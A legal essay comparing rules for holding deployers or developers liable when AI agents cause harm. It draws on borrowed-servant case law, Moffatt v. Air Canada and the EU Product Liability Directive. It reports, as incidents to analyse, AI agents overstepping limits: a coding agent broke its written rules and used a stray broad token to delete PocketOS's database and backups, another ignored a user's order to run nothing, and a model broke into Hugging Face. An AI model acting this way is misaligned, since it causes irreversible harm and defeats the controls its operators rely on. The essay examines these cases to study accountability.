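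Lord Justice May asked who had been entitled, and in theory obliged, to stop Strang from crawling through the duct. The answer was both CAT's fitter, who was in charge of Strang, and Darwell's foreman, who was on the spot. The court held the two firms liable in equal shares. Lord Justice Rix explained that neither firm was itself at fault, so there was no basis for giving one a larger share.

Rix doubted that control should be the only test. He would have asked whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that it was just to make both pay. Stevens, a legal academic, thought the ruling was wrong. He argued that if having enough control over someone made a person liable for what they did, parents would have to be vicariously liable for their children.

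Stevens's objection is a good argument against a rule based on control alone. Such a rule might also hold a consumer responsible for an agent asked to book a flight, since the consumer can usually tell it to stop. Rix's version would probably not hold the consumer responsible, because the consumer has no business for the agent to be part of. It would still apply to a deployer that had built the agent into its customer service.

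The Louisiana Supreme Court had already gone further. In *Morgan v. ABC Manufacturer*, Justice Knoll considered an accident at Goldin Industries' scrapyard. Edward Morgan, a Goldin employee, was cutting iron when a large piece fell from a crane and severely injured him. Morgan said Daryl Hines, a temporary labourer, had hooked it on badly. Hines worked for an agency, Worktec, which billed Goldin $7.65 an hour for him and paid him $5.00. Goldin supplied his tools, gave him instructions and could send him away from the yard, but only Worktec could fire him.

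The trial judge gave the jury ten factors for deciding whether Hines was a borrowed servant, and told them that if he was, Worktec owed nothing. The jury found that he was. Knoll's court reversed the judgment because Louisiana had abandoned the one-employer rule in 1978. In that case, Lejeune v. Allstate, one funeral home lent a hearse driver to another, and he drove past a flashing red light. The court added that a company whose business is lending workers remains liable for them while they are on loan. It sent the case back without deciding whether Worktec had to pay Morgan, because the parties still disputed whether Hines had hooked that piece of iron at all.

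Knoll's opinion also explains why courts applying two common tests had decided similar cases differently. Under the "right of control" test, the liable employer is the one that had the right to control the worker's specific acts at the time of the accident, on the theory that this employer was best placed to prevent it. Under the "whose business" test, it is the one whose work the worker was doing. Knoll found both tests unreliable in loan cases because both employers often meet them. The lender typically keeps broad authority over the worker while the borrower controls the details, and the worker's labour earns money for each of them. Courts that wanted to hold the lender liable emphasised its general authority, while those that preferred to hold the borrower liable emphasised its supervision on the day.

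Knoll preferred to ask whether the accident was characteristic of the business, the same reasoning under which the US government had to pay for the drunken seaman's damage to the drydock. Worktec sold labour by the hour, and careless labourers were a risk of that business. A developer that charges for each use of its model earns money in a similar way, and on this reasoning it could not avoid liability by pointing out that the customer wrote the instructions. But this was a minority position. Knoll listed decisions from ten other states in which courts still chose a single employer.

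### Which employer was better placed to prevent the injury

Under a comment to section 7.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, as Barker quotes it, liability for a lent worker should go to "the employer in the better position to take measures to prevent the injury". This resembles the economists' argument that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. But the comment's next sentence narrows the rule by defining an employer as in that position if it has the right to control the worker's conduct. If both employers have that right, a court can look at how they behaved and may find that one gave up its right by never using it.

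The Arizona Supreme Court applied this comment in 2010, when it reviewed Barker's decision. Bowen, a contractor, had supplied temporary workers to a copper smelter run by Phelps Dodge. Two of them removed access ramps and strung caution tape across the gap, although the smelter's safety rules required a proper barrier. James Tarron, who worked for Phelps Dodge, leaned on the tape, thinking there was a handrail behind it, and fell about eighteen feet. A jury assessed his damages at $1.5 million and put 60 percent of the fault on Bowen, 38 percent on Phelps Dodge and 2 percent on Tarron.

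In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc*, the contract gave Phelps Dodge no control over how two Bowen workers did their jobs. In practice, a Phelps Dodge supervisor assigned their work and ran the safety meeting before each shift, while Bowen's superintendent had no daily contact with them. The trial judge treated the contract as decisive and held Bowen liable. Chief Justice Berch sent the question of Bowen's liability back for a new trial, because the contract was only one piece of evidence about who had the right to control the work. Both companies could be liable if both had that right.

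Berch also rejected a central part of the Louisiana reasoning, which asks whether the worker was furthering the lender's business. She thought the question was no help, because lending workers is the lender's business and a lent worker always furthers it to some extent. The difference can decide who is liable. In Ruelas, an earlier Arizona case that Barker describes, an agency supplied nurses to a nursing home, and a patient was injured while they were giving an enema. The agency had checked the nurses' licences, tested their competence and paid them, but the home supervised their care of patients, and the court held that the agency was not liable. In Louisiana the agency would probably have remained liable, because supplying nurses was its business.

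Figura, in a law-review comment on military contractors, criticises courts that look only at who controlled the worker on the spot. He argues that they ignore the oversight a lender keeps throughout the loan. In his example, a contractor's driver causes a death while working under the US Army's control. If the driver counts as the Army's borrowed servant, the victim's widow cannot recover damages from the contractor, and the Army is immune from her claim. Figura would treat the driver as the servant of both the contractor and the Army.

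His criticism applies even more strongly to AI models. A developer's training affects every step an agent takes, including the one that causes the harm, while a nursing agency's checks on competence seem remote from one procedure on one patient. Yet under a test of on-the-spot control, the developer would look like the agency, because the developer was not there and gave no instructions about the job.

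### Workers who pass through an intermediary

An AI model often reaches its deployer through another company, as Claude Opus 4.6 reached PocketOS through Cursor. The Washington Supreme Court dealt with a human version of this arrangement in *Wilcox v. Basehore* (Wiggins, 2017), a case about the demolition of a former nuclear weapons site. A staffing company called Bartlett employed Steven Basehore, a safety planner, and supplied him to ELR, a small firm owned by a disabled veteran. ELR then supplied him to Washington Closure Hanford, the contractor in charge. The contractor paid $89 an hour. ELR kept $3.42 of this and passed $85.58 to Bartlett, which paid Basehore $58.71. ELR said it was in the chain only because the government would pay the contractor an extra $9 million if it gave enough work to firms like ELR.

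Basehore's safety plan failed to mention that a catwalk hatch had no guard chains. Dean Wilcox, who worked for the contractor, stepped through the open hatch and fell 50 feet onto concrete. He sued Bartlett and ELR.

Wilcox argued that the borrowed-servant rule should not apply to a worker who had been lent twice. Wiggins rejected this because the rule depends on who controls the worker, not on how the worker got there. ELR was not liable because it had no right to control Basehore's work. Bartlett was not liable because the jury found that the contractor had exclusive control over the planning that led to the accident. Bartlett had its own safety programme and expected Basehore to follow it, but Wiggins wrote that exclusive control is "task specific, not topic specific", so a lender can keep some authority over safety in general and still have no control over a particular safety plan.

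Wilcox's only remedy was workers' compensation from the contractor, and the jury never decided whether Basehore had been careless.

By this reasoning, a cloud company that only resells access to a model looks like ELR, but Cursor does not, because it wrote standing instructions for its agent and decided how the agent would use its tools. Under the task-specific approach, a developer could also accept that it had trained the model to behave safely in general and still deny that it controlled a particular deletion.

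### The ten factors and the PocketOS deletion

The ten factors from the Morgan trial are still a useful checklist, even though Knoll's court held that they could not release Worktec from liability. The table applies them to AI agents generally and then to the PocketOS deletion.

| Morgan factor | For an AI agent | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Right of control, beyond suggesting details | The developer shapes behaviour through training; the deployer sets instructions and permissions | Split between Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS |
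| Who selected the worker | The deployer chooses from the models on offer | PocketOS chose Cursor's agent and the Claude model |
| Who paid the wages | Nobody; the deployer pays the supplier a fee | No help |
| Who could fire the worker | The deployer can stop using the model; the developer can withdraw it from everyone | PocketOS for its own work, Anthropic for all customers |
| Who supplied the tools and workplace | Mostly the deployer, with help from tool providers | PocketOS supplied the files and Cursor the agent software; Railway issued the token |
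| Whether the job lasted a considerable time | One run may take minutes, but a subscription can last years | Unclear |
| Whose work it was | The deployer's | PocketOS's |
| Whether lender and borrower had an agreement | Usually the supplier's standard terms | Relevant, but unlikely to bind outsiders |
| Whether the worker accepted the new job | Software cannot accept or refuse | No help |
| Whether the lender gave up control | No, if the developer runs the model on its own servers; largely yes, if customers download it | Anthropic could still retrain or restrict the model |

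Suppose a car-rental firm sued over bookings it lost during the outage, which lasted 30 hours according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Suppose also the court was willing to treat the agent like a careless worker. The factors of selection, workplace and whose work it was all point to PocketOS. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, emphasises that the agent had production-level access, which came from a token in PocketOS's files. If the court had to choose a single employer, it would probably choose PocketOS.

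The result under the Mersey Docks test is less clear, because PocketOS and Cursor both had authority over how the agent worked and had used it in their written rules. Under May's approach in Viasystems, both would answer for the agent. Anthropic gave no instructions for the job, so it could reasonably argue that it controlled the model but not the task. That argument would probably fail under the Louisiana rule, because supplying models is Anthropic's business, just as supplying labourers was Worktec's.

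The comment to section 7.03 treats the right to control a worker as a sign that the employer could have prevented the accident. This is usually fair for human workers, who normally obey when a supervisor tells them not to do something. But the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, while a token with narrower permissions or a confirmation step would have stopped it. The right to give an agent orders is therefore much weaker evidence that whoever holds it could have prevented the harm.

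The borrowed-servant rule compares only the companies that supplied the agent with those that used it. Railway did neither, so it is largely outside this analysis. But Crane describes how Railway's API allowed the agent to delete the volume-level backups along with the database, and a court could still consider whether Railway had been negligent.

### Where the comparison fails

Lending a worker requires at least the worker's tacit consent, which software cannot give. In Denham v Midland Employers' Mutual Assurance (1955), Lord Justice Denning held that an employer cannot transfer a worker's contract without the worker's real consent. He regarded talk of a "temporary servant" as a device for making the borrower pay.

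Courts require the worker's consent to a loan partly because, as Wiggins explains, a borrowed worker who gets hurt may lose the right to sue their own employer. An AI model has no such right, so a court could drop the requirement without being unfair to anyone. But consent also settles whose orders the worker follows from then on. An AI agent follows several parties' instructions at once, and no event marks when one party's authority replaces another's.

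A more serious difference is that a developer may keep changing the model during the loan. Worktec could not alter how Hines hooked a load while he was in Goldin's yard. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it overnight, and the deployer's same instructions may produce different behaviour the next morning. It is hard to say that such a developer has handed over exclusive control, even for one task. If customers download the model and run it themselves, the developer is much more like a lender that cannot call a worker back. The same model can be available in both forms, so a rule for lent workers could lead to different results for two deployers whose agents made the same mistake.

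The equal split in Viasystems is also harder to justify when the developer and deployer keep changing the agent. Rix could divide the loss equally because only Strang was at fault. When an agent causes harm, the developer may be at fault for an update, or the deployer for setting a permission too widely, and a court would have good reason to give that party the larger share. May thought dual vicarious liability was most unlikely to arise where one of the companies was also personally at fault.

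Human workers also serve very few borrowers at a time, whereas thousands of deployers can use one model at once. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10,000 tasks, and each deployer runs 100 tasks a year. A single deployer would see the fault about once a century. A developer with 10,000 of these customers would have about 100 cases a year, if the customers reported them or the developer could detect them in its own records. The lender in the older cases knew one worker's history, and the borrower could watch that worker on the job. Bowen could have sent a supervisor to the smelter. A developer cannot put a supervisor in every customer's office, but it can correct the fault for all of them with one update.

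## The case for putting the duty on the deploying firm

A developer can correct a model for thousands of customers at once, but the deploying firm decides whether to connect the model to its own database. Several proposals would therefore make the deploying firm supervise its agents and pay when they harm outsiders, much as it does for its employees.

### Why the deployer

The first argument for putting the duty on the deploying firm is that it chose to use the agent. It could usually have done the job with people or ordinary software, or left it undone, so its choice exposes others to a risk they did not choose. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI agent to analyse patients' scans but could have carried on without it. The patients may not know the agent exists, so leaving them to bear the harm from a misread scan would not make anyone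 more careful.

The deployer sets the agent's instructions and access. It may be unable to predict what the model will do, but it can prevent the agent from deleting database records by giving it read-only access. The deployer also knows the setting. An airline knows which fares it refunds, and a hospital knows which test results cannot wait until morning, while the developer of a general-purpose model knows neither. The deployer keeps the revenue or savings from the agent's work, so if it must also pay for the harm the agent causes, it will weigh one against the other.

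Finally, the victim can usually find the deployer. A car-rental firm that lost its bookings in the PocketOS outage was a customer of PocketOS and may never have heard of Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. If it had to work out which company's component failed before it could claim, it would need logs it does not have.

None of these five conditions is enough alone, because a consumer also chooses to use an agent and a developer also profits from it. But the deployer usually meets all five, whereas the developer does not know the setting and the consumer controls few of the permissions.

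### Replacing an employee with an agent

A separate argument builds on the point in *Tort Law and AI* that the law should not favour a machine over a person who does the same job. A firm is liable for a clerk's careless mistakes even if it trained the clerk well, but the victim of an AI agent's mistake generally has to show that the firm itself was careless.

This difference can lead a firm to choose the more harmful option. In an invented example, a clerk's mistakes cost outsiders an average of $2,000 a year. An agent would do the job for $3,000 a year less, but its mistakes would cost outsiders $6,000. Switching would leave the firm and outsiders together $1,000 worse off. But a firm that has to pay for the clerk's mistakes and not the agent's would gain $5,000, because it would save $3,000 in running costs and stop paying for $2,000 of mistakes. If it had to pay for the agent's mistakes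 too, it would lose $1,000 by switching, so it would keep the clerk.

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes closing the gap by treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. A corporation would answer for an algorithm under the existing rules for staff if it had substantial control over the algorithm and derived substantial benefits from it. Diamantis writes that some corporations are already automating work to limit their liability. This motive is hard to prove, since lower wages and faster work are reason enough to automate. But the argument does not depend on that motive, because a firm that simply compares costs will also make the wrong choice in close cases like the one above.

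The gap may be wider for wrongs that require knowledge or intent. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019) explains that the law determines a corporation's state of mind mainly from that of its employees. If a trader knowingly rigs a price, a court can attribute that knowledge to the bank, but if the bank's trading algorithm rigs it, there may be no employee whose knowledge the court can attribute.

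Diamantis's test does not single out the deployer, however, since Cursor and Anthropic might also count as employers of the PocketOS agent. Diamantis also became more cautious about the existing models of vicarious liability. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) finds that most of them fail its criteria, which include good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption. The comparison with employees is a strong reason not to let a firm owe less because it switched to an agent, but it does not justify making the deployer the only party that pays.

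### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that travellers could fly first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

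Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

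Rivers based this on negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly making a false statement on which someone reasonably relies. He did not hold Air Canada vicariously or strictly liable. But the airline gave him no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he found that it had not taken reasonable care mainly because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. A deployer that cannot show how it checked its system is therefore likely to lose, which in practice is close to strict liability. Moffatt also did not have to find out who made the chatbot.

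The decision is good authority against a firm that blames its software, but it only weakly supports a general duty on deployers. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The chatbot only gave information, and the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Someone who was not a customer would need some other basis for a duty. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a better-prepared company might have had a defence.

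English law starts from a similar premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the group reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies, and that existing law can generally allocate it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version adds an analysis of non-delegable duties, which a firm cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else. A deployer that owes such a duty would gain little by arguing that it had chosen a reputable supplier.

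### Liability without fault for whoever runs the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whoever runs a model should be as liable for its actions as for their own, even if they were not careless. Its author wrote it after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The author believes regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm is fully responsible for it, because that party then spends money on preventing accidents instead of on paperwork to show it was not to blame.

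In the essay's examples, Google would be liable if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Anthropic if it ran Claude on Google's hardware, and a private person if they ran a DeepSeek model. This rule would often make the developer liable instead of the firm that deployed the agent. Customers cannot download Claude, so Anthropic or a cloud provider was probably running the model that deleted PocketOS's database, and neither Cursor nor PocketOS would have been liable. To make them liable, the rule would have to apply to whoever runs the agent, including its tools and permissions, and not just to whoever runs the model.

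A reader commenting on the essay makes a good argument for liability without fault. Under negligence, a company that studies how its agent fails may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff, so it has some reason not to do the research. If the company must pay whether or not it was at fault, it can only gain by knowing more. This advantage matters most while nobody has settled what careful deployment involves.

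The essay's proposal to extend the rule to criminal law is much less convincing. Commenters pointed out that American prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single wrong by an ordinary employee, so treating agents like employees would not justify charging a company over a single wrong by an agent. One commenter objected that even in a civil case, treating OpenAI as if it had hacked Hugging Face on purpose could lead to punitive damages far above the actual loss. A rule that only made the company pay for the damage would avoid both problems.

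### A duty that grows with knowledge

Herbosch would let victims who had not chosen to use an agent claim against both the developer and the deployer, so that both have a reason to take care. He rejects strict and vicarious liability for deployers. They would instead be liable if they relied on the agent unreasonably, and the standard would be stricter the more they knew about its limits. A doctor who uses a simple scan classifier and has a full account of its weaknesses would be close to strictly liable. Someone using a self-driving car, which can fail in a vast number of situations, would face a lower standard. The developer would be strictly liable unless the harm came from the deployer's informed choice. Where an agent greatly benefits the rest of society, he would spread some of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies.

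Current American law is less favourable to victims. Herbosch explains that deployers face only negligence liability and owe no general duty of care as deployers. A doctor owes patients a duty whether or not an agent is involved, but other victims may have no such relationship to rely on. What counts as reasonable care also depends on cost. Under the Learned Hand formula, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A deployer therefore need not check every output by hand if checking would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

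Negligence law requires that a defendant could have foreseen the harm, and some scholars think AI is too unpredictable for that. Herbosch replies that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. His argument assumes systems with specific tasks, and he accepts that it may weaken as agents become more autonomous. The argument still works well for permissions. Even a small deployer can know that a very complex coding agent with a powerful access token is able to delete a database, though it may have no idea how likely that is.

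### What the deployer would have to do

A workable duty has to consist of things a firm can do without access to the model. The EU AI Act already places some obligations of this kind on deployers of high-risk systems. For an agent, a deployer should do at least the following:

- Choose an agent suited to the job, test it on that job, and test it again after any update the firm learns of.
- Give the agent only the data, tools and commands its task requires, and keep other credentials out of files it can read. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish this "action control" from the older practice of controlling access to data.
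- Separate test systems from live ones, so that no credential in the test system works in the live one.
- Keep recent backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach them, and practise restoring them.
- Require a person to approve irreversible actions through a channel the agent cannot use.
- Name someone who answers for the agent and has the authority, time and knowledge to restrict it or switch it off.
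- Keep an interaction log, review it regularly and change the agent's permissions when the log reveals a problem.

Only irreversible actions need approval in advance. Herbosch warns of "alert fatigue", in which people who must dismiss frequent warnings become less careful about the important ones. An employee who approves 300 harmless commands a day will probably also approve a harmful one.

### Applying the duty to PocketOS

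PocketOS had taken some precautions. It had written safety rules for the project, given the agent a job in the staging environment and, as Crane emphasises, paid for the most expensive tier of model. He argues that the company did what the suppliers told their customers to do.

One token let the agent bypass the separation between the test and live systems. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) describes it as a long-lived token that the agent found on a developer's machine. It gave access to everything in the customer's account. A narrower token might have helped less than it seems, because the project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit which project and environment a command can reach, but not the kind of command. A project token for managing the live service's web domains could probably have deleted the live database too. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach was the more reliable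 precaution.

The backups are a clearer failure. PocketOS's recent backups were in the same Railway volume as the data, and Crane himself quotes the statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway kept separate copies for disasters, but PocketOS did not know whether it could recover anything from them. A daily copy with another provider would have reduced the loss from three months of records to about a day's, whatever caused the deletion.

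An employee responsible for overseeing the agent would have been more useful before the deletion than during it, by finding out what each stored token could do. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for that employee to stop it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the volume was already gone.

Under Herbosch's approach, PocketOS's responsibility would depend on what it knew or could easily have learned. It has a partial excuse for the token, because Railway did not make the token's powers obvious, but little excuse for the backups. Cursor's advertised guardrails gave PocketOS some reason to trust the agent. But Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug in one of them, after an agent kept running commands when its user had told it to run nothing. So PocketOS could have known, four months before its own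 accident, that written rules might not stop an agent. A court could fairly blame it for the backups and perhaps for the stray token, but not for the model's tendency to guess.

### What the deployer cannot do

PocketOS could not correct that tendency, because a deployer cannot inspect a commercial model's training or retrain the model. It can narrow the agent's access, stop using the agent, or write another instruction, which the agent may also ignore. It may not know which version of the model it is supervising, because a supplier can change the model without telling its customers.

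Supervision also takes expertise. Herbosch points out that a deployer that cannot evaluate an agent's output has to rely on the agent's explanation. If the deployer cannot judge the explanation either, its only real decision is whether to use the agent. A hospital may have specialists who can check a scan, but a small shop may use an agent for its accounts because nobody there understands accounting.

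A small deployer may also be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes. Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, treats this as one of the main considerations in deciding whom to hold liable. Suppose a firm has $200,000 in assets, and its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 million of harm. A precaution costing $5,000 a year would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile, because the expected harm is $20,000 a year. But the firm cannot lose more than $200,000, so the risk costs it only $2,000 a year on average, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

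A large company could create the same problem deliberately by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Commenters on the LessWrong proposal expected firms to do this. Even the largest companies could not pay for every harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, which is mainly about developers, warns that some AI harms would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance. Much smaller losses would bankrupt most deployers.

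### Bargaining, insurance and claims against the supplier

Defenders of a deployer's duty can reply that deployers will put pressure on their suppliers. Economists call this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase. If companies can negotiate cheaply, the one liable for accidents will pay or persuade the others to prevent them. Herbosch agrees that informed customers would favour better agents and so reward developers for improving them. But he doubts that customers can be informed enough, because developers cannot fully predict how their own models will behave.

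A large bank can refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier promises notice of updates, while a small company usually has to accept standard terms. Crane writes that Railway's customers had spent years asking for tokens with narrower permissions. Yet Railway added a delay to deletions made through its API within about a week of the PocketOS accident. These were different features, and Abdelwahab disputes part of Crane's description of the tokens, but Railway seems to have responded faster to bad publicity than to ordinary requests.

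Insurance is a better answer to the problem of payment. If the law required deployers to carry it, as it requires drivers to, victims could collect from small firms and from subsidiaries with few assets. An insurer could also refuse to cover a firm without separate backups, which would give small firms some of the expertise they lack. But an insurer cannot retrain the model either. It also needs a record of past losses to set premiums, and frequent model updates make old records less useful.

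A deployer could also pay the victim and then claim against its supplier. Herbosch would rightly bar the claim where the deployer's own carelessness caused the harm. The larger obstacle is that American product liability, like most negligence claims, does not cover purely financial losses, and many of an office agent's mistakes cause only financial losses. In those cases the deployer has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that contracts will often allocate the risk between an AI provider and its customer. Suppliers usually write these contracts to protect themselves, though some offer indemnities for particular kinds of claim.

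Compulsory insurance could therefore close most of the payment gap for ordinary losses. Bargaining and claims against suppliers would mainly help large customers, unless the law limited what suppliers could disclaim. None of these would let a deployer repair a model. That matters more when an agent does harm while using permissions it needs than in an accident like the PocketOS deletion, which better control of a token would have prevented. Air Canada could not have prevented its chatbot's false statement by removing the chatbot's permission to answer customers, because that was its job. The airline could test the chatbot, correct it as far as the supplier's controls allowed, or take it down.

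## The case for putting the duty on the model developer

A deployer that finds a fault in a commercial model can work around it, but only the developer can remove it. Some politicians and scholars would therefore place the main duty on developers. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that American law doesn't make clear whether a model's developer or its business customer would be to blame. Rossini (2026) wrote in December, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

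### One correction for every customer

In December 2021, a mother in Colorado heard her Amazon Alexa speaker suggest that her child plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that Amazon quickly issued an update to block similar answers. The update also protected families who had never heard of the incident, without their having to do anything.

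Fixing a model once can also be much cheaper than having every customer work around the fault. Suppose a model sometimes deletes files without checking what they contain, and retraining it would cost the developer $1 million. If the developer does nothing, each of its 10,000 business customers has to spend $2,000 on a filter that blocks most of these deletions. The filters cost $20 million in total and work less well than retraining would. Each customer's bill is small, so no single customer has much reason to press the developer to fix the model.

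The developer is also the only party that could notice a fault that each customer encounters once a century. To do so, it needs reports from customers or access to their records, and that access would reduce privacy. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that an agent with access to several of a person's accounts can infer things the person never disclosed, such as financial distress, cognitive decline or immigration status. A developer that read every interaction log would learn these things about millions of people, and many hospitals and law firms could not allow it to read theirs.

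A sensible duty would be narrower. The developer could collect incident reports, use software to search traffic for a few dangerous patterns, and have staff read a log only when a customer sends it or the software flags it. This would catch a mass deletion more easily than a wrongly refused refund, which looks like any other refusal.

Developers don't know what most of their customers use a model for, which is a good reason to limit their duty to faults that would matter in almost any job. A developer can't tell whether an airline's chatbot has described that airline's refund policy correctly. But it can train a model to look at a storage volume before permanently deleting it without knowing anything about the customer's business.

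A developer can change a model but may not be able to make it reliable. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs in February 2025, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard meant to make it ask before buying anything.

### Influence that continues after the sale

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies behind an AI agent keep influencing what it does while it is supposedly acting for the user. The maker of a hammer, by contrast, has no say in what the buyer does with it. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals" and describes their influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. She defines developers as the companies that design, build and market agents, so both Anthropic and Cursor would qualify in the PocketOS case.

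Lee argues that agency law gives courts no adequate way to reason about the developer's role. In an example from The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a developer gives a shopping agent standing instructions, hidden from the user, to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. An employer could sue a human assistant for breach of the duty of loyalty if the assistant secretly took commissions for steering the employer's purchases. Software owes no such duty, and the developer is formally neither the user's agent nor the person giving the software its task. Lee would adapt agency law's existing duties, including loyalty, to cover the developer's role.

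Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose a duty of loyalty on both developers and deployers of consumer agents, especially in areas such as finance and health. They doubt that disclosure would be enough, because a user rarely sees the options an agent rejected. Their main example is Amazon, which earns money from advertisers while its shopping agent recommends products. They show that Amazon has a motive to steer customers but don't show that it has done so.

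Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, put more weight on computer science. According to The Regulatory Review, they think the technical links between a developer and its AI agents may already restrain those agents more than the law restrains a human agent, and they want AI agents to explain their plans before acting. Even if they are right that this would work better than new legal rules, building in the explanations would mostly be the developer's job.

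Lee's argument is strong against a developer that says its responsibility ended with the sale, but it is less useful for accidents. Anthropic gained nothing when PocketOS lost its database, so a duty of loyalty would hardly have applied, and a duty of care would have been more relevant.

### Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence

Ramakrishnan would base that duty on negligence law. He is writing about foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and can do many kinds of work. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to their developers in the United States today. It requires them to take reasonable care towards anyone they foreseeably put at risk of physical injury, including people who have never used the model.

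The duty covers a developer's conduct as well as its finished product. A developer could breach it by protecting a model poorly against theft, or by giving a dangerous but properly working model to someone who should not have it. Because product liability depends on a commercial sale or distribution, it would often fail to cover these cases, as well as the 2026 intrusions by models during company tests.

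Negligence law has gaps for purely financial loss and distress, which would leave the victims of a fraudulent agent without a claim. Ramakrishnan would close these gaps by having courts recognise a duty of care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Courts could also base the duty on what consumers and outsiders clearly expect of a safe model. Either version avoids the main objection to vicarious liability, because the developer would be liable for its own carelessness and not for a wrong by the software.

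Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. Normally the family must show what the developer did wrong, which can require internal documents and expert witnesses. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a jury could find the developer careless based on proof that the model had clearly malfunctioned, but it wouldn't have to. Courts already allow a similar inference from some accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. A stronger version of the doctrine would require the developer to prove that it had taken care.

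Ramakrishnan suggests three ways to define a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates society's clear expectations about safety, or behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model. On its own, the last test would penalise companies that publish detailed standards and favour those that publish vague ones. He partly avoids this by counting intentions that a careful developer would have had.

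He accepts that families in the worst cases would probably find evidence of carelessness anyway. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida federal court declined to dismiss the case in 2025, and the parties later agreed to settle. But he worries that a heavier burden of proof makes lawsuits more expensive and settlements smaller.

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he doubts that any change in liability rules could fully solve this. Even a company that must pay regardless of fault may prefer that victims never learn its model was the cause, so the LessWrong commenter who thought strict liability would remove the disincentive was too optimistic. Ramakrishnan wants a regulator or neutral experts to check developers' investigations before anyone is hurt, which may matter more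 for oversight than the part of his proposal about lawsuits.

### The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective software. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December that year to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

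Software is a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to the preamble, this includes software accessed through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and the other products likely to be connected to it.

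An AI agent often has two manufacturers. A company like Cursor makes the agent, and a company like Anthropic supplies the model, which would probably count as a component. If a defective model makes the agent unsafe, the victim can recover the whole loss from either company. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or from the instructions the agent's maker gave it. Neither company can exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

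The rules on later updates are the most important part for oversight. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. A software manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from the software, an update or a missing safety update, and the matter is still within its control. Under the directive, control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can supply them, so it remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by the lack of a safety update it should have issued.

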